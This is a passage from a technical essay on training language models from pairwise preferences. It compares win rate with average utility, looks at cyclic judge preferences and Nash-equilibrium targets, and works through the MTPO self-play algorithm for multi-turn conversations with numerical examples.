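Yu's larger experiments used six standard control tasks and mostly took the preference labels from the true rewards. In the main test, the comparison method's scores did not differ significantly from GRPO's on any of the four tasks, but the runs were consistent enough to establish equivalence only on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, PPO with numerical rewards scored 4,488 and the comparison method scored 1,481. Adding the second network raised the comparison method's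 score to 2,196. Most of these tasks respond predictably to each action, so they hardly test the conflict between winning more comparisons and earning more reward.

A smaller experiment with five runs per task compared the detailed feedback with a single verdict on each whole trajectory, shared by all its actions. The two did about equally well on the easiest tasks, but on HalfCheetah the score was 1,094 with detailed feedback and −39 with a single verdict. GRPO's score fell almost as much, from 1,123 to 2, when it used only whole-trajectory rewards, so the drop came from the lack of credit for separate steps rather than the use of comparisons.

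Real judges made the method less reliable. Two Gemini models judged descriptions of landings correctly 64–66% of the time when they ranked or compared them, against 55–57% when they scored each one from 0 to 10. Yu then added a requirement to land on the left half of the pad, which the usual reward ignores, and trained policies on one model's rankings. These policies finished on the left in 99% of the episodes that didn't end in a crash, but they landed in only 27% of all episodes, compared with 92% for policies trained on labels from the true objective. Early in training, nearly every episode ended in a crash, and the judge did barely better than chance at comparing two similar crashes.

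### Which goal is better?

Average utility is a better measure than win rate when rare failures are serious. If one conversation in a hundred ends with advice that injures someone, removing that advice can raise the win rate by at most one percentage point, and a slightly friendlier tone in all the others might raise it by more. Average utility also ranks policies without cycles, and the ranking doesn't depend on the opponent.

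Win rates depend on the opponent. Against an opponent whose lessons always have utility u − 5, tutor A wins 99% of comparisons and tutor B wins 80%. Against one whose lessons always have utility u + 1, A wins 27% and B wins 40%. This matters for testing as well as training. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that popular benchmarks measure win rates against a fixed strong model such as GPT-4. Changing that model could change which of two tutors has the higher win rate.

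The case for win rate starts from doubts that utilities measure how much a difference matters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a large utility gap means only that judges almost always choose the same way. If they prefer a lesson without a spelling mistake to an otherwise identical one 99.99% of the time, the implied gap is about 9, although nobody would accept much risk of a failed lesson to avoid the mistake. Averaging such utilities could lead a trainer to prioritize spelling over teaching. Win rate limits this distortion because no conversation can count for more than one win or loss. It is also easy to interpret when each verdict comes from a different user, since it is then the share of comparisons in which users would choose this policy's conversation.

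Zhang and Ranganath prove that if a measure of a model rises with the preference probability when there is only one pair of texts to compare, and weights prompts and texts by how often they occur, it must be an average of h(P), where P is the preference probability and h can be any increasing function. This result is narrower than their claim that everything should be understood through win rate. If h(P) is log[P/(1 − P)] and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the measure is average utility up to a constant, so the theorem doesn't settle whether to maximize win rate or average utility.

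Their experiments don't settle the question either. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets with three choices of h, including those for plain win rate and average utility, and four strengths of KL penalty. Win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, and no choice of h was consistently best. How well the optimisation had gone predicted the results better than the choice of h did. The experiments used single replies, for which the theory predicts the least disagreement between the objectives, and judged the models by win rate, which favours the win-rate objective.

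When a tutor's worst lesson is only dull, the two goals will rarely disagree by much, and win rate is the safer choice because it doesn't rely on an assumed link between preferences and reward. When a few conversations can do real harm, a trainer should not rely on win rate alone. One remedy is to have the judge compare batches of ten lessons from each tutor. If she responds to the total utility of each batch, tutor B's win rate drops from 58.5% to 18%, because most of its batches contain at least one failure, and the full loss of utility is counted against the other lessons. This takes ten times as much reading, and people may not weigh ten lessons so evenly. Asking judges to choose between gambles would test more directly whether they would accept tutor B's risk.

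## What should count as the best policy when no reward explains the comparisons?

When the comparisons form cycles, every conversation may lose to another. A policy can still be unbeaten if it chooses at random among conversations that beat one another, so most research on general preferences aims for a Nash equilibrium.

### How consistent judges produce a cycle

The three groups of judges who rank thorough, friendly and brief lessons in different orders needn't be equal in size to produce a cycle. Suppose 40% of judges rank them thorough, friendly, brief; 35% rank them friendly, brief, thorough; and 25% rank them brief, thorough, friendly. Everyone outside the 35% group prefers thorough to friendly, so thorough wins 65% of those comparisons. Likewise, friendly beats brief 75% of the time, and brief beats thorough 60% of the time. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg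 Learning from Human Feedback* that the cycle appears whenever each group makes up less than half of the judges.

If every judge has a consistent ranking, such a cycle can only be so strong. Each judge can agree with at most two of the three links, so the three win rates can't add up to more than 200%. If the total is higher, some judges must have cyclic preferences of their own.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that when there are no ties, some reward is higher for whichever reply the majority prefers if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycles. The gap in reward can be any size. Checking every group of three replies is enough, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

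### How common are cycles?

Nobody seems to have measured how often people's comparisons of whole conversations form cycles. The available figures come from simulations and from automated judges.

Liu and colleagues simulated populations that divide at random among the six possible rankings of three replies, and about 6% of these populations had cyclic preferences. They also prove that with three or more judges, the probability of having no cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of replies grows. The proof assumes that each judge builds a ranking independently, by repeatedly picking one of the remaining replies with probability proportional to a fixed weight, and that no reply's weight exceeds another's by more than a fixed factor. Real judges may agree far more than this, particularly when some replies are plainly bad. A cycle also needn't include the best reply. In one of Liu and colleagues'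 examples, three replies beat one another in a circle, but a fourth beats all of them and is clearly the best choice.

Pásztor and colleagues found cycles on 57% of prompts in a more realistic test. They sampled 20 replies to each prompt from four language models and compared every pair by a vote of five automated scorers, which rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with the last two counting against a reply. If the scorers had ranked the replies independently at random, a prompt would have had about 80 cyclic triples on average, so the scorers must have agreed a good deal for 43% of prompts to have no cycle. The scorers were trained on human ratings, but on new examples each predicted which reply people had rated better only 59–78% of the time, so some of the cycles may come from their errors.

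A single language model can also give cyclic verdicts. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cycles in all four scenarios it tested with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, generally more often when the compared models were close in quality. It found more with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also reports fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. If this trend continues, some of today's cycles are mistakes that better judges will remove. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation, that a model may switch between several consistent rankings from one comparison to the next. The cycles would then resemble those of a divided population, and a more capable judge might still produce them.

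How much a cycle matters depends on its margins. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are very common when the alternatives are nearly equal. If every link in a cycle is a 52% win, any conversation chosen from it falls at most two percentage points short of an even split against its toughest opponent in the cycle. The choice of target matters much more when the wins are lopsided.

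### The Nash equilibrium

Munos and colleagues define the target as

π\* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

That is, we score each policy π by its win rate against the opponent π′ it does worst against, and choose the policy with the highest score. We can think of this as a game in which two players each choose a policy. Each player's payoff is their policy's win rate against the other's, so the two payoffs add up to one.

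To see that an unbeaten policy exists, let v be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee against any opponent. A win rate is an average over both players' choices, so by John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the second player has a policy that holds the first player to v. The players' roles are interchangeable, so the highest win rate the second player can guarantee is also v, which holds the first player to 1 − v. Therefore v = 1 − v, so v is one half, and a policy that guarantees this win rate is unbeaten.

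If a policy π\* wins at least half the time against every opponent, then no policy can win more than half the time against a second player who uses it. Both players can therefore use the same policy, so a trainer needs only one model. This policy may not be unique, but Munos and colleagues prove that adding a KL penalty for both players makes it unique.

The argument is made for a single reply, but it extends to conversations of limited length. A policy that never randomises is a complete plan, with one reply for every dialogue that could arise. If the number of possible replies and answers is finite, so is the number of plans, and the players can choose among plans at random. Instead of picking a plan at the start, the model can get the same results by randomising at each turn, because the dialogue so far contains everything it has already said. Harold Kuhn proved the general version of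 this result in 1953.

### Three lessons in a circle

Suppose the judges compare three lessons, A, B and C, and each row of the table gives one lesson's win rates.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 40% | 50% |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, with win rates that add up to 220%. If every judge ranked the three in order, the total couldn't exceed 200%. So if each judge always gives the same verdict on a pair, at least a fifth of the judges must have cyclic preferences.

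A tutor who always gives the same lesson will lose most comparisons with some opponent. The equilibrium gives A with probability 1/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 4/7. In a cycle of three, each lesson's share is proportional to the winner's margin over one half in the contest between the other two. B beats C by 10 points, C beats A by 20 and A beats B by 40, so the shares of A, B and C are in the ratio 10 : 20 : 40. One can check that no opponent gains an advantage:

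- A's win rate against the mixture is (1 × 50 + 2 × 90 + 4 × 30)/7 = 50%.
- B's is (1 × 10 + 2 × 50 + 4 × 60)/7 = 50%.
- C's is (1 × 70 + 2 × 40 + 4 × 50)/7 = 50%.

Any policy that mixes A, B and C also wins half the time. A has the smallest share, even though it wins by the largest margin, because that win is only useful against B. A tutor who gave A more often would lose more than half the time to one who always gave C.

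A Bradley–Terry reward gives a different answer. If the judges compare each pair equally often, the best fit puts A 0.69 above B and C 0.55 above B. A policy that maximises this reward always gives A. The fitted model predicts that A beats C 53% of the time, but A loses to C 70% of the time.

### Munos and colleagues' case against a fixed reward

The reward ranking also depends on which pairs the judges compare. Pásztor and colleagues illustrate this by leaving out one pair of a cycle. In the table above, a reward model trained without comparisons of A and C ranks A first. Leaving out A and B instead puts B first, and leaving out B and C puts C first. Even with all three pairs included, C overtakes A if the judges compare A with C more than 1.25 times as often as each of the other pairs.

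Munos and colleagues prove that if both replies in each training pair come from a policy π, the fitted Bradley–Terry model correctly predicts every reply's average win rate against π, even if its predictions for individual pairs are wrong. The predicted win rate rises with the reward, so the reward ranks replies by how often they beat the policy that supplied the data.

This makes a reward unreliable once training changes the policy. Suppose the tutor gives each lesson a third of the time, so the reward favours A. Training towards A makes B rarer. Once B's share falls below 2/7, A wins too few comparisons against B to stay ahead, and a newly fitted reward ranks C first. Training towards C makes A rare, which puts B first, and training towards B puts A first again. The three lessons get equal rewards only when the policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, which is the Nash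 equilibrium.

A preference model estimates the probability that a judge prefers one of two replies to the other. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, that estimate doesn't depend on how often each pair appeared, so Munos and colleagues argue that a trainer can keep the preference model between rounds of training and add to it, but has to refit a reward model from scratch. They acknowledge that the advantage is smaller with limited data, because a preference model is also less accurate on pairs unlike those it has seen. If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, the preference model has no such advantage, because the reward gaps are the same whichever pairs the judges compare.

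Their other argument concerns divided populations. In their example, three types of people each care about only one pair of replies and are indifferent about the other pairs. If 31.3% of people belong to the first type and 34.3% to each of the others, the policy with the highest reward always gives the first reply. If the shares are 35.3%, 32.3% and 32.3%, it always gives the second. The Nash equilibrium changes only slightly, from giving the three replies 34%, 34% and 31% of the time to giving them 32%, 32% and 35% of the time.

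The contrast assumes that nothing restrains the reward-maximising policy, and it weakens when a KL penalty is added. The fitted rewards in the first case differ by only about 0.04 from best to worst. With equal shares under the reference policy and a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the policy would give the replies 40%, 27% and 33% of the time. The equilibrium can also jump after a small change in a win rate. If B's win rate against C in the table fell from 60% to just above 50%, the equilibrium would give B a third of the time and C two thirds. If it fell just below 50%, C would beat both other lessons and the equilibrium would always give C. A KL penalty smooths this jump too.

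### Where the idea came from

The equilibrium was a voting rule before anyone used it to train a language model. In 1965, the French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed that when majorities form a cycle, voters should choose by a lottery that no other lottery beats on average. Peter Fishburn studied the rule in the 1980s under the name maximal lotteries.

Fishburn also developed a theory of individual choice that allows cycles, called skew-symmetric bilinear utility. It assigns a number φ(x, y) to each pair of options, with φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y), instead of a utility to each option. A person prefers one lottery to another if the average of φ is positive. One example of φ is P(x ≻ y) − ½. In 2015, Hugo Gilbert and co-workers used this theory to choose policies in Markov decision processes, which brought it close to comparing whole trajectories. The same year, Miroslav Dudík and co-workers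 studied a learner that repeatedly picks two options and sees which wins. They called the unbeaten mixture the von Neumann winner, the name that Wang and colleagues use for trajectories. Munos and colleagues then made it a target for training language models.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

Voting theory supplies some tests for a rule that turns majorities into a choice. The best known, Condorcet consistency, requires the rule to choose a reply that beats every other reply more than half the time, if there is one. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the Nash equilibrium passes this test and is unique when such a reply exists. They also prove that if no reply beats all the others, every equilibrium randomises. Under their model of judges, the probability that some reply beats all the others shrinks as the number of replies, n, grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, it falls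 as 1/√n with three judges and almost as fast as 1/n with many.

A Bradley–Terry reward can fail the same test even without a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. If the judges compare each pair equally often, B wins 74% of its comparisons and A wins only 51%, so the fitted reward ranks B first, whereas the equilibrium always gives A.

Smith consistency extends the requirement to cycles. It requires a policy to give only replies from the Smith set, which is the smallest group of replies in which every member beats every reply outside the group. All three lessons in the table are in this set. If we add a lesson D that loses to each of them, D is outside the set, so a consistent policy never gives it.

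Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked how much these properties depend on using win rates as the payoff. They replace each win probability t with Ψ(t), for some function Ψ, and look for the equilibrium of the new game. The policy is Condorcet consistent if and only if a loss is always worth less than a tie and a win is never worth less than a tie. For Smith consistency, when Ψ is continuous at one half, the gain from winning with probability t must also equal the loss from losing with that probability:

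Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½).

Many payoffs satisfy both conditions, but they can lead to quite different policies. The log-odds payoff, log[t/(1 − t)], amounts to average utility under the Bradley–Terry model and still makes sense when there are cycles. A payoff that counts only which option has the majority isn't continuous at one half, but Shi and colleagues prove separately that it is Smith consistent. The payoffs give these shares for the three lessons.

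| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| Log-odds | 12% | 25% | 64% |
| Majority only | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A trainer can therefore use consistency to decide which replies to exclude, but not how often to give the rest. Consistency also makes the method fairly robust to errors in the preference model. As long as the model predicts each majority correctly and its two probabilities for a pair add up to one, the policy stays within the Smith set. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use don't guarantee that the probabilities add up to one. For example, a language model that favours whichever text comes first can give each reply a 60% chance of winning when that reply comes first. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results fixes this.

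Preference matching is a stricter requirement, under which the policy must reproduce a target that reflects the whole range of people's preferences. If 73% of people prefer one reply to another, a natural target gives the preferred reply 73% of the time, while the Nash equilibrium gives it every time. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff that a trainer could learn from pairwise preferences guarantees a unique equilibrium matching such a target, even if the Bradley–Terry model is true. A trainer who wants the model's replies to represent the population in this way needs another method.

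### Is an unbeaten policy a good one?

When one conversation beats all the others, the equilibrium ignores how large the wins are. In the example with 51% and 99%, one could argue that B is the better choice, because it almost ties with A and beats C by a wide margin. The argument for A is that the tutor never has to give C, so B's result against C is no reason to prefer B to A. I find this convincing when the percentages only reflect how many people prefer each lesson. It is less convincing when they reflect how much better one lesson is, as under the Bradley–Terry model, because B's large win is then evidence about its quality. Neither argument covers the case in which a small majority gains little and a large minority loses a lot, because a choice between two conversations doesn't show how much each person cares.

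Randomising is the most obvious drawback. Pásztor and colleagues object that it is undesirable where people need consistent answers, and a company might reasonably dislike a tutor whose teaching style depends on chance. Because later replies in a conversation can depend on earlier ones, the policy can settle on one style early and keep to it. Each lesson can then be coherent, even though chance still affects which lesson a student gets.

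Liu and colleagues see the randomness as a benefit, because it preserves minority preferences that a reward-maximising policy would suppress. But offering a mix of lessons doesn't ensure that each student gets the kind she likes. With the groups of 40%, 35% and 25% above, the equilibrium gives thorough lessons 50% of the time, friendly ones 20% and brief ones 30%. Friendly lessons have the smallest share even though 35% of the judges like them best. If students have the same preferences as the judges, 34.5% of them get their favourite lesson, compared with 40% if the tutor is always thorough. A tutor could do better than either by asking each student what she wants.

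The equilibrium also depends on which policies are allowed. If A were unavailable, the best policy would always give B; without B, it would always give C; and without C, it would always give A. This may be a problem in practice, because a trainer never considers every possible conversation. Adding a lesson that loses to all the others changes nothing, though, and adding an exact copy of B only splits B's share. The reward ranking is less stable, because adding copies of B to the training data gives A more wins.

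The proof that an unbeaten policy exists also requires that the players can mix policies freely. If the tutor has to give the same lesson every time, every choice in the table is beaten by another, and the most it can guarantee is a 40% win rate, by always giving C. A neural network can randomise, but it may not be able to represent every mixture, so the guarantee of one half is only approximate for a real model.

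### Other games, other targets

Pásztor and colleagues avoid randomising by letting one player move after the other. A Leader gives a reply, and a Follower reads it and tries to give a better one. The Leader's best choice is the reply with the highest win rate against its strongest rival. Without a KL penalty, the Leader never needs to randomise, because the Follower sees the actual reply. In the resulting Stackelberg equilibrium for the three lessons, the Leader gives C and the Follower answers with B. The Leader wins only 40% of these comparisons, ten percentage points less than randomising would guarantee.

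The Follower is useful when a user can reject a reply and ask for another. With three equal groups of users, three independent samples from the Nash equilibrium include a given user's favourite 70% of the time. One reply from the Leader and then two from the Follower always include it, because the Follower moves around the cycle. However, any method that avoided repeating replies would do as well in this example. The approach also suits drafts and summaries better than whole conversations, since a tutor can't revise a lesson and teach it again to a student who has already heard it.

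In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) are more concerned with bad outcomes than with randomness. They object that an average win rate can't distinguish a reply that most people find acceptable from one that some love and others hate. They replace the average with a risk measure that gives extra weight to bad results. Suppose one reply wins 50% of the time against every rival, and another wins 90% against half of its rivals and 10% against the rest. Both average 50%. If the measure averages only the worst half of the results, the first reply scores 50% and the second 10%.

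Changing the payoff in this way could have required two separate models, because the two players' risk-adjusted payoffs no longer add up to a constant. Horwitz and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty, there is still a unique equilibrium in which both players use the same policy. This holds because adding a constant to every payoff shifts the risk measure by that constant, so both players still rate each reply in the same way. The most cautious measure rates a reply only by its worst match-up, so it would favour C in the table, as the Stackelberg Leader does.

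The main version of the framework applies the risk measure to the opponent's replies. This wouldn't penalize the tutor who gives four students in five a slightly better lesson and fails the fifth, because her failures depend on which student she is teaching, not on the opponent's replies. The framework also allows a risk measure over prompts or groups of people, which fits that problem better if the trainer knows which groups to separate.

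Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, instead address possible errors in the preference table itself. A 60% win rate measured from 100 comparisons has a margin of error of about ten points, and an error that large could change whether any rival beats C in the table. They therefore consider every table within a chosen distance of the estimate, and choose the policy with the highest win rate under the worst combination of table and opponent.

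In a simpler version, suppose each win rate in the table could be off by up to ten percentage points in either direction. The ordinary equilibrium then guarantees a win rate of only 41%. A policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 19%, 23% and 58% guarantees 44%. No policy can guarantee 50%, because the adversary now chooses the judges as well as the opponent.

This extra power makes the problem much harder to solve. The usual minimax argument no longer applies, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximate game whose value exceeds the true guarantee by at most a small error that the trainer can control. The trainer also has to decide how much error in the table to allow for. Concentration inequalities can give a suitable allowance for sampling error, but not for the difference between future users' preferences and those of the judges.

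Other researchers have proposed games with more than two players, in which each policy competes against a population of opponents. If each player's payoff is its average win rate against the others, and all players use the same policy at equilibrium, that policy is also the equilibrium of the two-player game. Adding players changes the target only if the opponents differ or the payoff is not an average.

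## How is the Nash equilibrium computed when the verdict comes only at the end?

An unbeaten policy exists for conversations of limited length, but there are too many possible plans to find it by listing them all. Even if the tutor and the student each had only two things to say at each turn, a five-turn lesson would allow about two billion plans. Practical algorithms start from an existing policy and improve it one reply at a time, even though the judge compares only finished conversations.

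Shani and colleagues compute the Nash equilibrium with Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), a self-play algorithm. The policy competes against a copy of itself, and the copy changes whenever the policy does.

### The game with a KL penalty

MTPO solves a version of the game in which each player pays for departing from the reference policy μ. The first player's payoff is

J(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − α · KL(π ‖ μ) + α · KL(π′ ‖ μ),

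where α is the strength of the penalty, written β in earlier sections. Each player receives what the other one pays, so the two payoffs still add up to one.

Shani and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. To prove that one exists, they use a minimax theorem, which requires a way to blend any two policies into one. At every point of a lesson, the blended tutor weights the two tutors' replies by how likely each tutor was to reach that point. It then produces every dialogue as often as if someone had picked one of the two tutors at random before the lesson, and its KL penalty is no higher than the average of theirs. The equilibrium is unique because MTPO's policies converge to any equilibrium of the game, and a single sequence of policies can't converge to two different ones.

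Because the KL term is a sum with one term per turn, a trainer can apply the KL penalty for each reply at the turn where the model gives it.

### Scoring a reply against a whole conversation

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually rely on a Q-function, which gives the average total reward that follows a reply. With comparisons there is no reward to add up, so Shani and colleagues define a Q-function that depends on two policies:

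Q(xₕ, yₕ) is the average of [P(x ≻ π′) − α · (KL(π ‖ μ) at turn h + … + KL(π ‖ μ) at turn H)].

The policy π gives reply yₕ in the dialogue xₕ and continues to the end, producing the finished conversation x. The opponent π′ holds a separate conversation, starting from the opening prompt. In self-play, π and π′ are both the current policy.

The opponent's starting point affects which reply scores higher. Take the lessons A, B and C from the previous section, where A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 70%. Suppose the tutor reaches them in two turns. Answering at once leads to lesson A, and asking a question leads to a choice between B and C. The reference policy picks each option half the time, so it gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each.

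If the opponent also started after the question, it would give B or C with equal probability. B would win 55% of those comparisons and C 45%, so training would favour B. But a tutor that always gives B after asking would learn not to ask, because A beats B 90% of the time, and would end up always giving A, which loses to C 70% of the time. When the opponent instead starts from the opening prompt, it gives A in half its lessons. C then wins 57.5% of the time and B only 32.5%, so training favours C.

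### Two updates by hand

In round t, MTPO changes the policy at every dialogue x by making the new probability of each reply y proportional to

μ(y | x)^(αη) · πₜ(y | x)^(1 − αη) · exp(η · Q(x, y)),

where η is the step size. The first two factors form a weighted compromise between the reference policy and the current one. The last factor shifts probability towards replies with higher scores. The step size is η = 2/(α(t + 2)), so it shrinks as training goes on.

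Suppose α = 0.1 and the tutor starts from the reference policy. At the opening, answering at once scores 0.55 and asking scores 0.45, the average of 0.575 for C and 0.325 for B. The first step size is 10, so the 0.1 lead makes answering about 2.7 times as likely as asking. After a question, C leads B by 0.25 and becomes about 12 times as likely as B.

| Updates | Tutor answers at once | Tutor gives C after asking | Score for answering | Score for asking |
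|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 73% | 92% | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 40% | 97% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 33% | 78% | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Equilibrium | 35% | 81% | 0.45 | 0.51 |

(The scores leave out the KL cost of the first turn, which is the same for both replies.)

The first update moves the tutor towards answering at once, because asking still leads to the weaker lesson half the time. The same update also corrects the second turn, so asking then wins 61% of comparisons, or 0.57 after subtracting 0.04 for that turn's KL cost. Answering falls to 0.46 because the opponent now gives B, the lesson that A beat easily, in only 2% of its lessons. The second update therefore moves the first turn back towards asking, which the tutor now does 60% of the time.

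After ten updates, the tutor gives A 33% of the time, B 15% and C 52%, each within about two percentage points of its equilibrium share.

### Why local updates solve the whole game

Improving each reply separately could go wrong if the gains didn't add up. Suppose the opponent uses the starting policy, and a new tutor always asks and then gives C. Leaving the KL costs aside, the new tutor wins 57.5% of the time, 7.5 points more than the starting policy. Those points come from the two turns as follows:

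- Asking scores 0.45, which is 0.05 below the starting policy's average at the opening.
- C scores 0.575, which is 0.125 above the starting policy's average after a question.

The sum is 0.075, which equals the whole gain. Shani and colleagues prove that this equality holds for any two policies facing the same opponent, with the KL penalties included. The scores come from the old policy and are averaged over the dialogues that the new policy reaches. A trainer can thus adjust the policy separately at each dialogue and still know the effect on the complete game.

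The proof that MTPO converges tracks the divergence from the equilibrium policy π\* to the current policy πₜ.

1. At each dialogue, one update multiplies this divergence by at most 1 − αη. It also adds an error proportional to η² and a term that depends on how the replies of πₜ and π\* score against πₜ.
2. Averaging over the dialogues that π\* reaches, the terms that compare replies add up to η · [J(πₜ, πₜ) − J(π\*, πₜ)]. The first payoff is one half, because πₜ is playing itself. The second is at least one half, because nothing beats π\*. The difference is never positive, so the proof can drop it.
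3. What remains is a divergence that shrinks by a factor of 1 − αη in each round and picks up a small error. With the step sizes above, the bound on the divergence falls in proportion to 1/t.

The penalty is essential to the last step. If α were zero, the factor would be one, and the bound would never shrink.

### How much does the theorem promise?

The result is Theorem 4.2, which bounds the divergence after t updates by

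KL(π\* ‖ πₜ) ≤ 32 · H · Q̄² / (α²(t + 1)).

Q̄ is an upper bound on the size of the scores. It is at most the larger of 1 and 4αH · log(1/μ_min), where μ_min is the smallest non-zero probability that the reference policy assigns to any reply.

For a conversation of ten turns with α = 0.1 and μ_min = 0.01, Q̄ is about 18.4, and the bound is about 1.1 × 10⁷/(t + 1). Shani and colleagues also prove that the equilibrium's divergence from the reference policy can't exceed 1/(2α), which is 5 here. Training starts from the reference policy, so the divergence is at most 5 before any updates, and the theorem's bound doesn't fall below 5 until after about two million updates. A sharper bound in their appendix is 16 times smaller but still takes about 136,000 updates to fall below 5.

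These figures prove convergence but don't estimate training time. In the two-turn example, Theorem 4.2 guarantees only that the divergence after ten updates is below 582, while the actual divergence is about 0.002.

A μ_min of 0.01 is also optimistic for a language model. If the least likely reply has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 1%, log(1/μ_min) is 50 times as large, and the bound grows 2,500-fold.

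The theorem assumes a finite table with a separate entry for every dialogue and reply, and that every entry is updated. It also assumes exact scores, which depend on the judge's preference probabilities and on how users respond. The theorem is therefore about the number of updates, not the number of verdicts. It doesn't cover the neural-network version of MTPO, which has to estimate its scores from samples.

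Replacing the win rate in the Q-function with a learned reward turns the same updates into a multi-turn version of RLHF. Shani and colleagues prove that this version converges to the best policy for that reward and the KL penalty, with a bound of the same form. Measured by this bound, computing an equilibrium is no harder than maximising a fixed reward, even though the win rates, unlike the reward, change with the opponent during training.

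### Playing against a more cautious copy

MTPO builds on Nash-MD, an algorithm that Munos and colleagues designed for single replies. In Nash-MD the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, which gives each reply a probability proportional to

πₜ(y | x)^(1 − αη) · μ(y | x)^(αη).

The next policy maximises its win rate against this mixture, minus a KL penalty for moving away from it. Shani and colleagues extend the idea to conversations in a variant, MTPO-τ, that uses the mixture both to finish the conversation and to act as the opponent.

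In the two-turn example, MTPO and MTPO-τ make the same first update because the starting policy is the reference policy. They differ from the second update onwards. MTPO computes its scores with a tutor who answers at once 73% of the time and gives lesson C after 92% of its questions. MTPO-τ uses a mixture that answers at once 58% of the time and gives C after 70% of its questions. The mixture still gives lesson B fairly often, so the scores reflect how each reply does against B.

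The bound for MTPO-τ has 9 in place of 32 and applies to the mixture policy. Both bounds are too loose to show that MTPO-τ is faster. In practice, MTPO-τ needs an extra policy that MTPO doesn't. The exact mixture is also hard to compute for a language model because it requires summing over all possible replies. Munos and colleagues approximate it by interpolating between the two models' raw scores for the next token.

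### Equilibrium from learners that adapt

Another way to compute the equilibrium starts from algorithms for rewards that change from round to round. The regret of such an algorithm is the extra reward that the best fixed policy would have earned over the same rounds. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its regret per round shrinks towards zero, however the rewards change.

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) (Swamy et al., 2024) needs only one learner of this kind. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li et al., 2026) describes SPO's rewards as win rates on samples from the current policy.

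One learner is enough because its average win rate against itself is one half in every round. If its regret after K rounds is R, no fixed policy can have won more than ½ + R/K of its comparisons against the policies used in training. So when R/K is small, no fixed policy can win much more than half the time against a tutor who picks one of those training policies at random for each lesson. For example, if R were 10√K, every rival's win rate would be at most 51% after a million rounds.

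This argument, however, covers the mixture of all the policies used in training, not the last policy, which may still be circling the equilibrium. To use the mixture, a company would have to store every version of the model. MTPO's theorem avoids this problem because it applies to the last policy.

Wang and colleagues find the equilibrium through a game with two copies of the conversation process. Each player controls the model's replies in one copy. The copies run independently, and only the judge's preference connects them. Each player must choose replies without seeing the other conversation. Otherwise, a tutor who saw that the rival had given A could always respond with C, but a tutor at work has no rival lesson to look at. Wang and colleagues prove that both players' equilibrium policies in this game are unbeaten in the original problem.

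If the judge's preference depends only on the final states, each player can run a no-regret algorithm separately:

1. Each player holds one conversation.
2. The judge compares the two final states.
3. The winner receives a reward of 1 at the end, and the loser receives 0. All earlier steps earn nothing.
4. Both players update their policies and start again.

One known algorithm for finite tables needs at most S²AH³/ε² pairs for this, up to constant and logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A is the number of possible replies. At ε = 0.1, no rival wins more than 55% of the time. Unlike MTPO's theorem, this result bounds the number of verdicts, and the players start without knowing the judge's preferences or how users respond.

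The method still needs a discouraging amount of data. A tutor with 1,000 states, ten possible replies and five turns would need about 125 billion pairs of conversations. The method applies to whole-conversation comparisons, but S is then the number of possible dialogues, unless the judge can decide from a summary of the conversation.

Wang and colleagues also give a version for large problems in which d known features describe the users' behaviour and the rewards. It needs about d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷ pairs. With ten features, five turns and ε = 0.1, that is about 6 × 10²³ pairs. This is only an upper limit for one algorithm, but it shows that a polynomial guarantee can be of little practical use.

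When preferences depend on the whole trajectory and the states don't record all of it, Wang and colleagues return to optimistic maximum likelihood estimation. The learner now keeps a set of plausible preference tables as well as a set of plausible models of the users. The amount of data needed again grows as 1/ε², multiplied by measures of the two sets' complexity. Searching through all the candidates would take a lot of computation for a language model.

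They leave open whether a trainer could find an unbeaten policy by solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fixed reward. SPO removes the second learner, but its reward still changes whenever the policy does.

### Competing at every step

*Multi-Step Preference Optimization via Two-Player Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues) and *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* both have the players aim for a high win rate across all the steps of the conversation, whereas MTPO's players compete only over finished conversations.

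The two goals can favour different tutors. Suppose one tutor is ahead at four of five steps but ends so badly that the judge prefers the rival's complete lesson. The first tutor wins four comparisons out of five if every step counts equally, but loses under MTPO. The goals agree if only the last step counts.

Comparisons made partway through a lesson could show a trainer where it went wrong. But the judge would again have to guess how a turn will affect the rest of the lesson, as in turn-level comparison. The approach therefore seems better suited to tasks with visible progress at each step, such as a long calculation, than to a lesson where the benefit of an early question appears only later.

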